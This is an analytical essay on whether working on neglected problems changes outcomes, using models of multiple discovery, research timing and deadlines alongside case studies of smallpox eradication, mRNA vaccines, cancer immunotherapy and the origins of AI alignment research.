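Lists of multiples and studies of races can only count discoveries that somebody made. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price suggested thinking about the rest by imagining 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach up at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples end up with one hand on them, 264 with two or more (the same number as Merton's multiples), and 368 with none. In this model, there can be many multiples even when people miss more than a third of what they could have found.

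The modern rates imply that people miss far more. If ideas attract an average of m discoverers each, and chance alone decides who finds what, then

share of ideas that nobody finds = e^(−m)

Let m be the average number of people who discover each available idea in a given period. When m is small, the share of discoveries with more than one discoverer is about m/2. If that share is 3 per cent, m is about 0.06, so nobody finds about 94 per cent of the available ideas in the period. The 94 per cent estimate is too low because some ideas are more obvious than others, and the obvious ones account for many of the double discoveries. Most of the missed ideas may be trivial, and people may find others later. But a list of multiple discoveries leaves out all the missed ideas, so a reader who looks only at that list may easily conclude that someone else would always have made the discovery.

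The studies of deaths are limited in a different way, because they cover the life sciences, which are crowded. American medical schools and academic medical centres alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015. When a leading scientist dies, thousands of people in neighbouring subfields have the training and equipment to take up the same questions. A field of 20 people may have no such neighbours, and outsiders may not know it exists. Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying their results to other kinds of science. They also point out that a dominant figure may help a field in its infancy, when it needs shared assumptions and methods. The death of an established leader in a large field is therefore a poor guide to what happens if one of the first people in a small field leaves.

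### Do multiples show that a discovery was inevitable?

Philosophers have questioned the inference that a discovery was bound to be made because several people made it independently. The stronger form of inevitability is that any successful investigation of a subject must reach basically the same results. Its opponents think that science could have been just as successful with different theories. *Multiple discoveries, inevitability, and scientific realism* (2021) argues that even a large number of independent discoveries of the same thing does not support the first view over the second.

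*Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024), from the newsletter Measure for Measure, points out that two scientists who have never met may have read the same textbooks, used the same instruments and learned to ask the same questions. Darwin and Wallace, for instance, had both read Thomas Malthus on population. So when two such scientists reach the same result, we can't tell whether scientists with a different background would have reached it too. Perhaps there could have been a successful physics without quarks. The newsletter also draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that scientists adjust their theories, instruments and ways of analysing data until they fit together. Even a very stable mature science might then have become stable in a different form if it had started differently.

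In *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, the biologist and philosopher Telmo Pievani warns that people easily mistake a chain of coincidences for destiny once they know how it ended. In the early 1900s the chemist Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask that did not shatter, because an evaporated solution had left a film inside it. This led him to invent shatterproof glass, which he put to use only later, when cars had created a need for it. Pievani points out that nobody can rerun history to check whether cars would have led somebody to invent it anyway. For the same reason, nobody can show that the glass would have gone uninvented without Benedictus.

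These arguments help the proponent of neglected problems less than they might appear to. A biologist who wonders whether her work is replaceable wants to know what other people will do in the next few decades, not what science would look like in a different history. Those people share her background, which makes them more likely to find what she would have found. A dozen of her colleagues can be about to think of a result even if it is quite contingent in the philosophers' sense. And a result that is inevitable in the long run can still arrive too late to be useful.

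The philosophers' point does bear on her choice in one respect, though. If rivals reach the same result because they know the same things, knowing something they don't makes her harder to replace. The newcomers who did well after the stars' deaths had brought ideas from other fields. A physicist who moves into biology, or a biologist who takes up a problem that only engineers have studied, may see possibilities that one more person with the usual training would miss.

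She may also have more influence on how a field develops than on whether it reaches its main results. In a second essay, *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy argues that people can greatly change the timing, order and details of new technologies, but that the major ones will probably appear sooner or later. He thinks an approach often gets an early lead by accident and then keeps it, because success attracts more people and money. In Moscow, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov spent four decades attracting gifted students, including the teenage Vladimir Arnold, to the areas he had helped to develop. American mathematicians, who had nobody like this pair, did far less in those areas than one would expect from a community of their size.

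## What is gained if the work would have been done later anyway?

A scientist who makes a discovery that others would have made later still brings it forward. Cotton-Barratt treats this as the usual case in research, since if one person leaves a problem alone, other people generally solve it later. The value of this acceleration depends on how much sooner the solution arrives and how much good it does in the time gained.

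### How much sooner does the solution come?

Suppose a problem takes a fixed total of W person-years, whoever does them. The field solves it on the day its accumulated work reaches W. If a newcomer puts in one extra person-year before then and nobody else changes their plans, the others only have to reach W − 1, so they finish one person-year early. If N people are working on the problem by that time, they do one person-year of work in 1/N of a year. Therefore

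time gained = 1/N years

For example, a field that stays at 1,000 people needs 30 years to do 30,000 person-years of work. If one more person does one of those person-years, the field needs 29.999 years and finishes about nine hours sooner.

| People in the field when the solution arrives | Time gained by one extra person-year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 days |
| 1,000 | 9 hours |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes |
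| 100,000 | 5 minutes |

A 40-year career would bring the solution forward by about two weeks in the field of 1,000, and by three and a half hours in the field of 100,000.

She also saves somebody else a year of work at the end, which that person can spend on another problem. Cotton-Barratt counts this as a second benefit. It is worth less if it comes far in the future or if the other problem matters less. He thinks it rarely changes the estimate by more than a factor of two.

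Someone who joins a field early doesn't deserve extra credit because the easiest discoveries are still available. A reader pointed this out on a forum where the Global Priorities Project had posted an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord on the timing of such work. If she takes an easy problem, she leaves harder ones for everyone else, and the two effects cancel out. The person who would have solved the easy problem moves on to the next one, and so on down the line, until the field finishes its last problem slightly sooner.

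### A field that is small now and large later

A field that is neglected today but will be crowded later offers less than it seems to. An extra person-year brings the solution forward by one year divided by the size of the field when the solution arrives, however small the field was when the work was done. If a field has 100 people today and will have 10,000 when it succeeds, an extra person-year gains 53 minutes, rather than the 3.7 days calculated from its present size. Its advantage over a field that stays at 100,000 people is then a factor of 10 instead of 1,000.

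Nobody knows when the solution will come, and an extra person-year brings it forward by much more if it comes early than if it comes late. Suppose the field of 100 people grows at a steady percentage rate, and its total work to date grows at the same rate. Suppose also that the solution is equally likely to come during each doubling of that total, up to a hundredfold increase. An extra person-year then brings the solution forward by 3.7 days if it comes almost at once, nine hours if it comes when the field has 1,000 people, and 53 minutes if it comes at 10,000. The average over all the possible dates is about 19 hours, roughly twice the nine hours for the middle of the range.

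In Cotton-Barratt's version of this calculation, the expected gain depends on how much people spend on the problem today, not on how fast that spending is growing. This is surprising, but a fast-growing field of a given size has little past work behind it, so each new year adds a lot to the total and makes an early solution more likely. People who have no idea how hard two problems are can therefore fairly compare the fields' current sizes. The comparison is misleading when they have good reason to think one problem will take far more work than it has received so far.

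All of these figures are based on the assumption that other people's plans stay the same. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is about right in the very short term. Later, the researcher's work may attract people to the field by showing that progress is possible, or put them off by using up the best opportunities.

### What can early work do besides add hours?

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives several reasons why early work may do more than add to the total hours worked.

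One gain is that early work can set a field's direction. Suppose 1,000 researchers are using a method that will never work, and it would take them two years to notice. If one researcher persuades them to drop it a month sooner, she saves 83 person-years of effort and brings the solution forward by a month. A year of her ordinary research in the same field would bring it forward by nine hours.

Early work can also make the field grow. Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. In the field that grows from 100 people to 10,000, a hundredfold return would exactly offset the later crowding, since 100 person-years in a field of 10,000 gain 3.7 days, the same as one person-year in a field of 100.

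A model in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives the same answer in a different way. It assumes that a field grows only because of the work already in it, so that 1 per cent more work to date means 1 per cent more at every later date. If a field of 100 people has been growing by 20 per cent a year, it has done about 500 person-years of work so far, and one more person-year raises that total by 0.2 per cent. At 20 per cent a year, the field takes a hundredth of a year to grow by 0.2 per cent, so it stays 3.7 days ahead of where it would have been, however large it later becomes. Under this assumption, the field's present size is the right N after all.

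Cotton-Barratt considers the assumption unrealistic, and most fields probably lie between the extremes of 53 minutes and 3.7 days. People also join a field because of a disaster in the news or a new government grant. A recruit, like a discovery, might have come later anyway. If she persuades a student who would otherwise have joined two years later, she has added two years of work to the field, not a whole career. Ord adds that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

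Starting early also helps because some work has to happen in sequence. A builder can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before finishing the ninth, and a study that follows patients for ten years takes ten years however many scientists work on it. If such a study is holding up the solution, starting it a year earlier brings the solution a year closer. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* argues that the same applies to AI, where hiring ten times as many people won't make the work go ten times as fast. Researchers who wait until powerful systems are close will know more about them, but they will be in a hurry because somebody less careful may go first.

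Ord argues, however, that work done closer to when it is needed is better aimed. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to making AI safe may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work, or that later tools would have made it much easier. Ord calls this nearsightedness, and thinks it quite plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. If so, a person-year of such research in the field that grows to 10,000 people would gain about five minutes.

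Nearsightedness weakens some of the reasons for starting early more than others. Someone who can't tell which research will be useful in 20 years may steer a field in the wrong direction, and starting a long sequence of steps early gains nothing if it is the wrong sequence. Ord is least sure about the argument from sequence, because the examples he knows from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most. Nearsightedness least weakens the case for building up money, influence and recruits, since these can be redirected to whatever turns out to matter. In a very young field, then, the strongest case for working early is probably that it brings in other people.

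The first people in a field still have reasons to do research as well as recruit. Ord accepts that some early research is necessary to find out whether a danger is real and to make the subject respectable. Early research can also attract recruits, as Muehlhauser said of MIRI's technical problems. An early paper may bring the solution only a few minutes closer by itself, but it may do much more good if three able students join the field because of it.

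### What does a day's delay cost in cancer research?

Solving a problem even a few minutes sooner can matter a lot if the problem is large enough. In *IARC's Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026), the International Agency for Research on Cancer and the American Cancer Society estimate that 9.8 million people died of cancer in 2024. That is about 26,800 deaths a day, or 1,100 an hour. A day's delay will probably mean more deaths in future, since the two organisations expect annual new cases to rise by 67 per cent by 2050.

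Suppose that cancer research will one day end the 9.8 million deaths cancer causes each year, and that 100,000 people will be working on it when it does. One extra person-year of work would bring that day forward by about five minutes and prevent about 98 deaths (9.8 million divided by 100,000). A disease that kills 98,000 people a year and has 1,000 researchers when a cure is found offers the same return, because an extra person-year brings the cure forward a hundred times as far, but each hour gained saves a hundredth as many lives.

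The estimate that a single year's work would prevent 98 deaths is far too optimistic, because medical research has improved health gradually and nobody knows whether it will ever end cancer deaths. Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014) describes Cotton-Barratt's more realistic estimate for medical research as a whole. He guessed that the world puts the equivalent of $600 billion a year into it, including the time of talented people, and that each year's work yields about two million years of healthy life. By these figures, an extra $1 million moves the field forward by 1/600,000 of a year, or about 53 seconds.

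The field keeps this lead, but the lead shrinks as spending grows. If spending grows by 3 per cent a year, it doubles in about 24 years, and the work that $1 million bought then puts the field ahead by only half as much time. If returns are logarithmic, all the later benefits together are about 33 times the benefit in the first year (1 ÷ 0.03). If spending grew by 10 per cent a year, they would be only about 10 times as large.

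The estimate is about $8,500 per year of healthy life, with a rough 90 per cent confidence interval of $2,000 to $36,000. If a cancer researcher costs $200,000 a year, one more year of her work produces about 24 years of healthy life. That is a little less than one life, if 30 healthy years count as a life, but it is still a lot for one year's work, since the British doctor in Lewis's estimate saves only one or two lives in a whole career.

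### When there is a deadline

Some solutions are useful only before a certain date, unlike a cure for cancer, which would be welcome whenever it came. Cotton-Barratt's example is breaking a cipher to read a single message, with techniques that nobody expects to need again. If the message gives the time of an attack, breaking the cipher a day sooner helps only if it moves the solution from after the attack to before it. The extra day is worth nothing if the work would otherwise have finished a week before the attack or a month after it.

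Let D be the number of years by which the solution would miss the deadline, with a negative number meaning that it arrives in time. If she brings the solution forward by a time t, she changes the outcome only when D is between 0 and t. When t is short, the chance of this is t multiplied by the probability density of D at zero, so

change in probability ≈ time gained × probability density of a near tie

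If the solution has about a 2 per cent chance of coming in the first year after the deadline, the density is about 2 per cent per year. Gaining a month then raises the chance of success by 2 ÷ 12, or about 0.17 percentage points.

A density of this size can easily arise when both dates are very uncertain. Apart Research's *Safety timelines* (2022) assumed, for illustration, that researchers would work out how to make AI safe in about 2037, give or take ten years. Using public forecasts of when general AI would arrive, it estimated a 59 per cent chance that the safety work would finish first. If the gap between the two dates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 years, the density of a near tie is just under 2 per cent per year. The density would be close to zero if everyone knew the dates were 30 years apart, and much higher if everyone expected them to fall in the same year.

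*AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that even small speed-ups could be crucial if they mean a protective technology arrives before a dangerous one. This is true, but a small speed-up will rarely change which arrives first. If 1,000 people are working in the field around the time of the deadline, one person-year brings the protective technology forward by a thousandth of a year. At a probability density of 2 per cent per year, that has a 1 in 50,000 chance of changing the outcome. In a field of 100,000 people, the chance is 1 in 5 million.

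Postponing the deadline by a month raises the chance of success as much as finding the solution a month sooner. In a field of 1,000 researchers, gaining that month would take about 83 person-years of research, so someone who postponed the deadline by one day would do as much as nearly three researchers working for a year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that each year's delay in building superintelligent AI would lower the risk from it by about one percentage point, because researchers would have another year to prepare, while asteroids and other natural disasters would add only 0.0001 points of risk. The essay's case for delay is less certain once it includes engineered pandemics and other dangers from new technology, which a safe superintelligence might prevent.

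### When nobody knows the deadline

An uncertain deadline is a reason to do some research early, even though distant problems are harder to see clearly. If the deadline comes soon, only the people already in the field can help, and each of them does a large share of all the work the problem will ever get, whereas a late deadline gives thousands of others time to join.

In the 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt compared research that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years with research that would help if it took 20 to 70. The median guesses he collected from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that the late problem would receive 10 times as much work in total, and that present work on the early problem was 1.5 times better aimed. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 10 × 1.5 = 3.3, so an extra hour on the less likely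 problem was worth about three times as much.

The result depends heavily on the guesses. For the total amount of work alone, the guesses ranged from 1.4 to 30 times as much. The result also leaves out any effect on the growth of the field. When Cotton-Barratt used the model in which past work drives all growth, the late problem came out about one and a half times better.

The answer may also depend on the person. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that people who already know the subject and can start at once should probably prepare for an early deadline. Donors may do better preparing for a somewhat later one, because it takes years to train researchers and build organisations that can use large sums well.

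Projects that take years to pay off can still be worth starting. In *Broad timelines* (2026), Ord says he used to think there was no time to write another book about the dangers of AI, since a book needs about five years to have much effect. But he put the chance that AI would transform the world within five years at only about one in five, so the book would keep 80 per cent of the value it would have had with no deadline. Losing 20 per cent may not change which project is best, because a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. The 80 per cent figure assumes that the book will be just as useful whenever it appears. It should be lower if a dozen other people are likely to have written similar books by then.

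## Which individuals changed the outcome of a neglected problem?

People who recommend working on neglected problems often cite individuals who took one up and changed history. Such examples support the argument only if the result would otherwise have come much later or not at all. To judge that, we need to know how neglected the problem was, who else was close to solving it, and what the person added that others could not have.

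### Viktor Zhdanov and smallpox

Effective altruists often cite Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister. In 1958 he proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox, which killed about 30 per cent of people who caught its severe form. The last natural case occurred in 1977. MacAskill has called Zhdanov "the best person who ever lived", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2020* (2020), which announced a prize in his memory.

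The announcement also cites a UNICEF estimate that eradication has saved close to 200 million lives, or nearly 5 million a year since 1977. But the historian Erez Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative*, puts deaths in 1967 at about 2 million. The UNICEF estimate can be right only if annual deaths would have risen far above that level without eradication, for instance because of population growth. It also measures the effect of the whole campaign, not Zhdanov's contribution to it.

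MacAskill's own estimate is more careful, because he accepts that somebody would probably have started a campaign anyway. In a passage from *Doing Good Better*, which a reader quotes in the forum thread *Who is the person, who, if they hadn’t lived, the world would …*, he supposes that Zhdanov brought eradication forward by a decade and so prevented 10 to 20 million deaths. This implies 1 to 2 million deaths a year, but *Eradicating Smallpox v. World Peace* (2015) quotes the same book as saying that smallpox killed 1.5 to 3 million a year. The estimate also depends on the assumption of a decade, for which the passage gives no evidence.

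Most countries already vaccinated against smallpox in 1958, so the neglected problem was eradicating it everywhere, which almost nobody was working on. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of WHO's official history, describes two attempts at eradication before Zhdanov's proposal. The countries of the Americas agreed on a regional programme in 1950. Before 1966 the regional health organisation never spent more than $75,000 a year on it, and governments largely paid for their own national campaigns. By the end of 1958 the disease had stopped or nearly stopped spreading everywhere in the region except Brazil, Colombia and Ecuador. Zhdanov had not heard of the regional programme. In 1953 Brock Chisholm, the head of WHO, proposed a worldwide campaign costing about $131,000 a year. Delegates from nine countries objected, and the British delegate called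 the problem vast and complicated. In 1955 the member states dropped the idea. The same year they agreed, almost without dissent, to eradicate malaria, which was much harder and more expensive.

Chisholm's failure helps show what Zhdanov added. Chisholm held a higher office and had the same idea five years earlier, but no large country backed him. Zhdanov represented a state that had just returned to WHO after nine years away and had stopped smallpox from spreading at home by 1936. That state also offered 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which keeps in hot climates. The Center for Global Development says eradication became a practical goal only in the early 1950s, when a vaccine that needed no refrigeration was available, so nobody could have succeeded much sooner.

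It is less clear how far the proposal was Zhdanov's own. According to the official history, the initiative came from him. But Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, found that the Soviet government had sent WHO officials a first version in March 1958 and negotiated over it in private. MacAskill leaves out this preparation and attributes the result to the force of Zhdanov's arguments.

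WHO's members approved the smallpox programme unanimously in 1959 but hardly paid for it, giving it 0.2 per cent of the regular budget between 1960 and 1966. For several years its only full-time staff were one medical officer and a secretary, while the malaria division had 28 professionals at headquarters. In 1966 the members approved $2.4 million for the following year by a margin of two votes. *In praise of Viktor Zhdanov* (2012), which calls him the most important person of the last millennium, mistakenly attributes this margin to the vote on his original proposal. In the 1966 debate the Soviet delegation supported a smaller budget, with about $1 million for smallpox. Three fewer votes might therefore have shrunk the programme rather than ended it.

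According to Manela, American delegates stayed silent when Zhdanov argued for smallpox eradication in 1958 and 1959, because Washington was backing the malaria programme. But by 1962 several American health experts were naming smallpox as the best candidate for eradication, and in 1965 President Johnson, who wanted to show goodwill to poor countries during the Vietnam War, promised American support. If these experts would have proposed a campaign in 1965 without Zhdanov, then his work led to the proposal being made about seven years earlier.

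The delay could also have been much longer. By the mid-1960s the malaria programme was failing and had discredited the idea of eradication. UNICEF refused to support the smallpox campaign, and the head of WHO thought its goal was unachievable. Expanding an existing programme that Soviet delegates kept bringing up may have been easier than starting a new one in that climate.

Even if we knew the length of the delay, we would need to know how many people would have died during it. Smallpox cases were already falling. Our World in Data's *Why are there differences between reported and estimated cases of smallpox* quotes estimates of 50 million cases a year in the early 1950s and 10 to 15 million by 1967, so cases were halving roughly every seven and a half years. Suppose that smallpox killed 2 million people in 1967, and that the expanded programme would have taken ten years to reduce deaths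 linearly to zero, whenever it started. The table shows how many more people would have died if the programme had started later.

| Delay | If yearly deaths had stayed at 2 million until it started | If they had kept halving every 7.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 million | 2.8 million |
| 7 years | 14 million | 5.5 million |
| 10 years | 20 million | 7 million |
| 20 years | 40 million | 9.8 million |

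For a ten-year delay, the figure in the last column is the 13 million deaths during the delay plus 4 million during the late programme, minus the 10 million people who would have died during a programme that started on time. This figure may be too low, because Zhdanov also caused some of the earlier decline. Bhattacharya and Campani write that India and Pakistan ran pilot projects after the first WHO resolutions and launched national campaigns in 1961 and 1962. But many countries had been vaccinating for years before he spoke.

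Donald Henderson, the American who led the expanded programme, may have mattered more than *In praise of Viktor Zhdanov* suggests. It argues that he matters less because someone else would have taken his job. But when senior WHO staff cut the programme's headquarters budget in 1966, Henderson offered to withdraw unless they restored it, and they did. A more compliant candidate might have accepted the cut. Henderson himself told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization (2008) that his team were mainly catalysts and that the countries did the job.

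The Future of Life Institute divided its prize between Zhdanov and William Foege, an American epidemiologist. Foege developed the strategy of finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it, which saved a great deal of vaccine. Zhdanov's 1958 report had already recommended a similar system of tracing and isolating cases, first used in the English city of Leicester, but the resolution that followed left it out.

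*In praise of Viktor Zhdanov* also notes that he took part in the Soviet biological weapons programme. An estimate of his total impact would have to include that work, which the figures for lives saved leave out.

### Katalin Karikó, Drew Weissman and messenger RNA

Katalin Karikó comes closer to the usual picture of a lonely researcher on a neglected problem. A Hungarian biochemist, she moved to the United States in 1985 and joined the University of Pennsylvania in 1989. She wanted to use messenger RNA, which carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins, as a medicine. Funders repeatedly rejected her applications, and the university demoted her in 1995. A few years later, she met the immunologist Drew Weissman at a photocopier. He wanted to make an HIV vaccine and had research funding.

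Karikó and Weissman's main obstacle was that laboratory-made messenger RNA caused inflammation. They noticed that some natural kinds of RNA did not, and that these contained many chemically altered building blocks. In 2005 they reported that replacing one building block, uridine, with a slightly different form greatly reduced the immune reaction. In 2008 they showed that the change also made cells produce more protein. Both the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines use a close relative of this altered building block. Karikó and Weissman won the Nobel Prize in 2023.

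The field was small, but other researchers already shared Karikó's general aim. Researchers in Wisconsin got mouse muscle to make proteins from injected messenger RNA in 1990, and a French group tested a messenger RNA vaccine against influenza in mice in 1993. By 1996, a team at Duke University was using the molecule to train immune cells against cancer. In Germany, CureVac's founders began developing medicines from unaltered messenger RNA in 2000. Karikó mostly lacked money and a secure job.

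Other scientists also came close to the specific discovery. In 2006 a German group led by Veit Hornung and Gunther Hartmann reported that a different immune sensor did not respond to RNA with altered building blocks. Companies making drugs from much shorter pieces of RNA were changing the RNA's chemistry for similar reasons. Someone would probably have tried altering messenger RNA in the same way within a few years. But there is little sign that others were racing to do it. Weissman expected calls after the 2005 paper, but hardly anyone phoned.

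For COVID-19, a delay in the discovery would have mattered only if it left companies unprepared when the pandemic began, almost 15 years after the paper. If somebody else had made the discovery in 2010, companies might still have had time to build on it, though with less experience, but they almost certainly would not have been ready if nobody had made it until 2018. The early result also helped create the companies. Derrick Rossi, a Harvard biologist, used altered messenger RNA to reprogramme cells and then helped found Moderna in 2010. Karikó joined BioNTech in 2013.

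CureVac's COVID-19 vaccine gives some idea of what would have happened without the discovery. It used unaltered messenger RNA and was 48 per cent effective in its main trial, while the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines had been about 95 per cent effective in theirs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because CureVac tested its vaccine later, when new variants had spread, and used 12 micrograms per dose, compared with 30 for Pfizer–BioNTech and 100 for Moderna. But the low dose may have resulted from using unaltered RNA, which causes stronger side effects.

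Admirers often credit Karikó and Weissman with saving millions of lives. The best-known estimate behind such claims comes from Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London, who modeled the epidemic with and without vaccines over the first year of vaccination and concluded that vaccines had prevented 19.8 million deaths. That figure covers every COVID-19 vaccine, and many countries relied on ones without messenger RNA. The analytics company Airfinity estimated that in 2021 AstraZeneca's vaccine, which used a modified virus, saved 6.3 million lives and Pfizer–BioNTech's saved 5.9 million.

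Even the 5.9 million figure is relative to having no vaccine at all, but without Pfizer–BioNTech's, people would have waited for another one. If other manufacturers could have protected three quarters of those people in time, the vaccine's counterfactual effect was about 1.5 million lives. John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated in 2025 that all COVID-19 vaccines together saved only 2.5 million lives between 2020 and 2024, which would shrink every figure in proportion. The vaccines also needed other inventions, such as the tiny fat particles that carry the RNA into cells. If any one of these had been missing, as many people might have died as if Karikó and Weissman's invention had been missing.

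Karikó knew how to make messenger RNA and kept working on it when it was damaging her career. Weissman knew how to measure the immune response and could pay for the experiments. Perhaps nobody else had both kinds of knowledge and a reason to combine them, but Karikó and Weissman each had only one kind.

### James Allison, Tasuku Honjo and the brakes on the immune system

James Allison worked in a neglected area of cancer research. In the early 1990s thousands of scientists studied cancer, but few expected much from treatments that use the immune system, because several earlier ones had disappointed. Allison, an immunologist at Berkeley, was studying T cells, which attack infected and abnormal cells. French researchers had found CTLA-4, a protein on T cells, in 1987, but nobody knew what it did.

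Several groups worked out the function of the protein CTLA-4 at almost the same time. Jeffrey Bluestone's laboratory in Chicago reported in 1994 that it acts as a brake on T cells, and Allison's laboratory reported the same in 1995. That year, two other teams bred mice without the protein, and the mice died when their immune systems attacked their own bodies. If Allison had stopped in 1994, the discovery would have been delayed by a few months at most.

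Allison's larger contribution was to ask what would happen if a drug blocked CTLA-4, a brake on the immune system, in an animal with cancer. Bluestone was more interested in transplants and autoimmune disease, where the aim is to calm the immune system. In 1996 Allison and his colleagues Dana Leach and Matthew Krummel reported that an antibody against CTLA-4 made tumours disappear in mice. Allison then spent several years looking for a company to develop the treatment for patients, and a small company, Medarex, eventually did.

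American regulators approved the drug, ipilimumab, in 2011. In its main trial, 23.5 per cent of patients with advanced melanoma who received it alone were alive after two years, compared with 13.7 per cent of those who received an experimental vaccine instead.

Tasuku Honjo's laboratory in Kyoto had discovered a second brake, PD-1, in 1992, while looking for genes involved in cell death. By 2002 his group and Lieping Chen's in the United States had both shown that blocking this pathway slowed tumours in mice. Regulators approved the first PD-1 drugs in 2014, and they work better than ipilimumab. In a later melanoma trial, 44 per cent of patients who took the PD-1 drug nivolumab were alive after five years, compared with 26 per cent on ipilimumab and 52 per cent on both. Allison and Honjo shared the Nobel Prize in 2018.

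Suppose that without Allison, patients would have had no such drug until 2014. Melanoma killed about 9,000 Americans a year at the time. If ipilimumab had reached all of them and permanently saved one in ten, roughly the gain in the trial, having it three years earlier would have saved about 2,700 American lives. The estimate should be lower because not all of these patients received the drug, and some who were alive after two years died later.

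That calculation wrongly treats the two lines of work as independent. Medarex also helped to develop nivolumab. The drug company Merck had been preparing to license out its own PD-1 antibody, and gave it priority only after seeing ipilimumab's results in 2010. Without Allison, the PD-1 drugs might have come later too, and they now treat many more kinds of cancer than ipilimumab does. If he brought the whole group of drugs forward by even a year, the gain is far larger than 2,700 lives.

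Patients also depended on the people who ran the trials. Pfizer had a similar CTLA-4 antibody but stopped its main melanoma trial in 2008, when the drug did not seem to be helping. The companies behind ipilimumab had changed their trial to measure how long patients lived instead of how often tumours shrank, and they waited for the survival results.

Allison's story supports the argument from crowding only if we count the people who were asking his particular question. If we count all cancer researchers, the argument implies that he should have worked elsewhere. The large field also helped him, because he could use a protein that others had discovered and a company that already knew how to make antibodies. Someone equally isolated in a small field would have had to do much more of this work alone.

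### Who founded AI safety?

Yudkowsky has said that he more or less founded the field now called AI alignment, in which researchers try to give powerful AI systems goals that are safe for humanity. He says he began working on it in 2001, when, in his view, nobody else found it rewarding enough to work on. Unlike with smallpox eradication, we don't yet know the outcome, so we can only ask whether the field started earlier because of him and whether that helped.

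The warning was much older. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want. In 1965 I. J. Good added a condition to his prediction of an intelligence explosion, that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. All three were famous among their colleagues, but none started a research programme on the problem. Hardly anyone else did for the next 35 years, which suggests that stating the danger clearly was not enough to create a field.

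The Singularity Institute was founded in 2000 to build advanced AI as soon as possible. Yudkowsky soon came to think that such a machine would be dangerous by default, and in 2001 he published a book-length plan for making one friendly. Wiener and Good had written about the problem earlier, but Yudkowsky added an organisation, a long series of essays and, eventually, a community of readers willing to work on it.

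The philosopher Nick Bostrom was the person most likely to have done this without Yudkowsky. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, Ough (2025) writes that Bostrom studied AI as a student in Sweden and was writing about existential risks by 2001. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with a grant that paid for a few people for three years. Its early research was mainly about the ethics of human enhancement, and it didn't focus seriously on AI until the early 2010s. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then reached people whom Yudkowsky's essays had not, including Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Ough describes a later donation from Musk as the first major funding for technical work on AI safety.

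Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's contributions are hard to separate. They belonged to the same online group, the Extropians, who hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. Ough says they often corresponded, and they later wrote together. Bostrom had the interest, training and position to write a similar book alone, but without Yudkowsky he might have written it later or given AI only the one chapter he first intended.

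Unlike Yudkowsky and Bostrom, Stuart Russell was a leading AI researcher who had co-written the field's standard textbook. Its first edition, in 1995, included the question of what would happen if AI succeeded. Russell began to warn publicly about the danger in 2014 and opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. By then AI was improving quickly, and other researchers might have become worried even if they had never heard of Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

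Suppose the field would have started in 2014 without either of them. If an average of five people worked on the problem during the 13 years before that, they did 65 person-years of research, which a field of 400 people does in two months. As with other early fields, most of the benefit must have come from the people and money that the first researchers attracted. For example, Ough notes that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who both spent time at Bostrom's institute, went on to help create reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and every major language model now relies on it.

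The same early work may also have made dangerous AI arrive sooner. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that the Singularity Institute organised. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been exaggerating, perhaps to tease Yudkowsky. But if Yudkowsky brought dangerous AI even two months closer, that alone would cancel the two months of research.

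Yudkowsky thinks he has failed. In 2024 his institute announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. He has the best claim to have started the field early, but it doesn't follow that he made the world safer.

### The people nobody tells stories about

We remember Zhdanov because smallpox disappeared. Learning what usually happens when someone takes up a neglected problem requires counting the failures too, and most of them leave no record. Organisations are a better source than biographies because they keep files on projects that did not work. Before smallpox, public health agencies had tried and failed to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria from large parts of the world. Given that record, the biologist René Dubos was reasonable to predict in 1965 that eradication programmes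 would become a curiosity on library shelves.

The argument can hold even if few attempts succeed. If Zhdanov saved 7 million lives and 99 other officials with equally promising plans achieved nothing, the average is 70,000 lives each, far more than a doctor saves in a career. But if 100,000 people made similar attempts, the average is 70. Nobody knows which average is closer to the truth, and learning more about Zhdanov would not settle it.

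Stories of success also make persistence look wiser than it is. Karikó kept going after years of rejection and was right, but a scientist with a hopeless idea may keep going just as long. The reviewers who turned her down may have been right about most similar applicants, even though they were wrong about her. To learn how much her persistence should encourage others, we would have to follow everyone whose grant applications failed in the same years.

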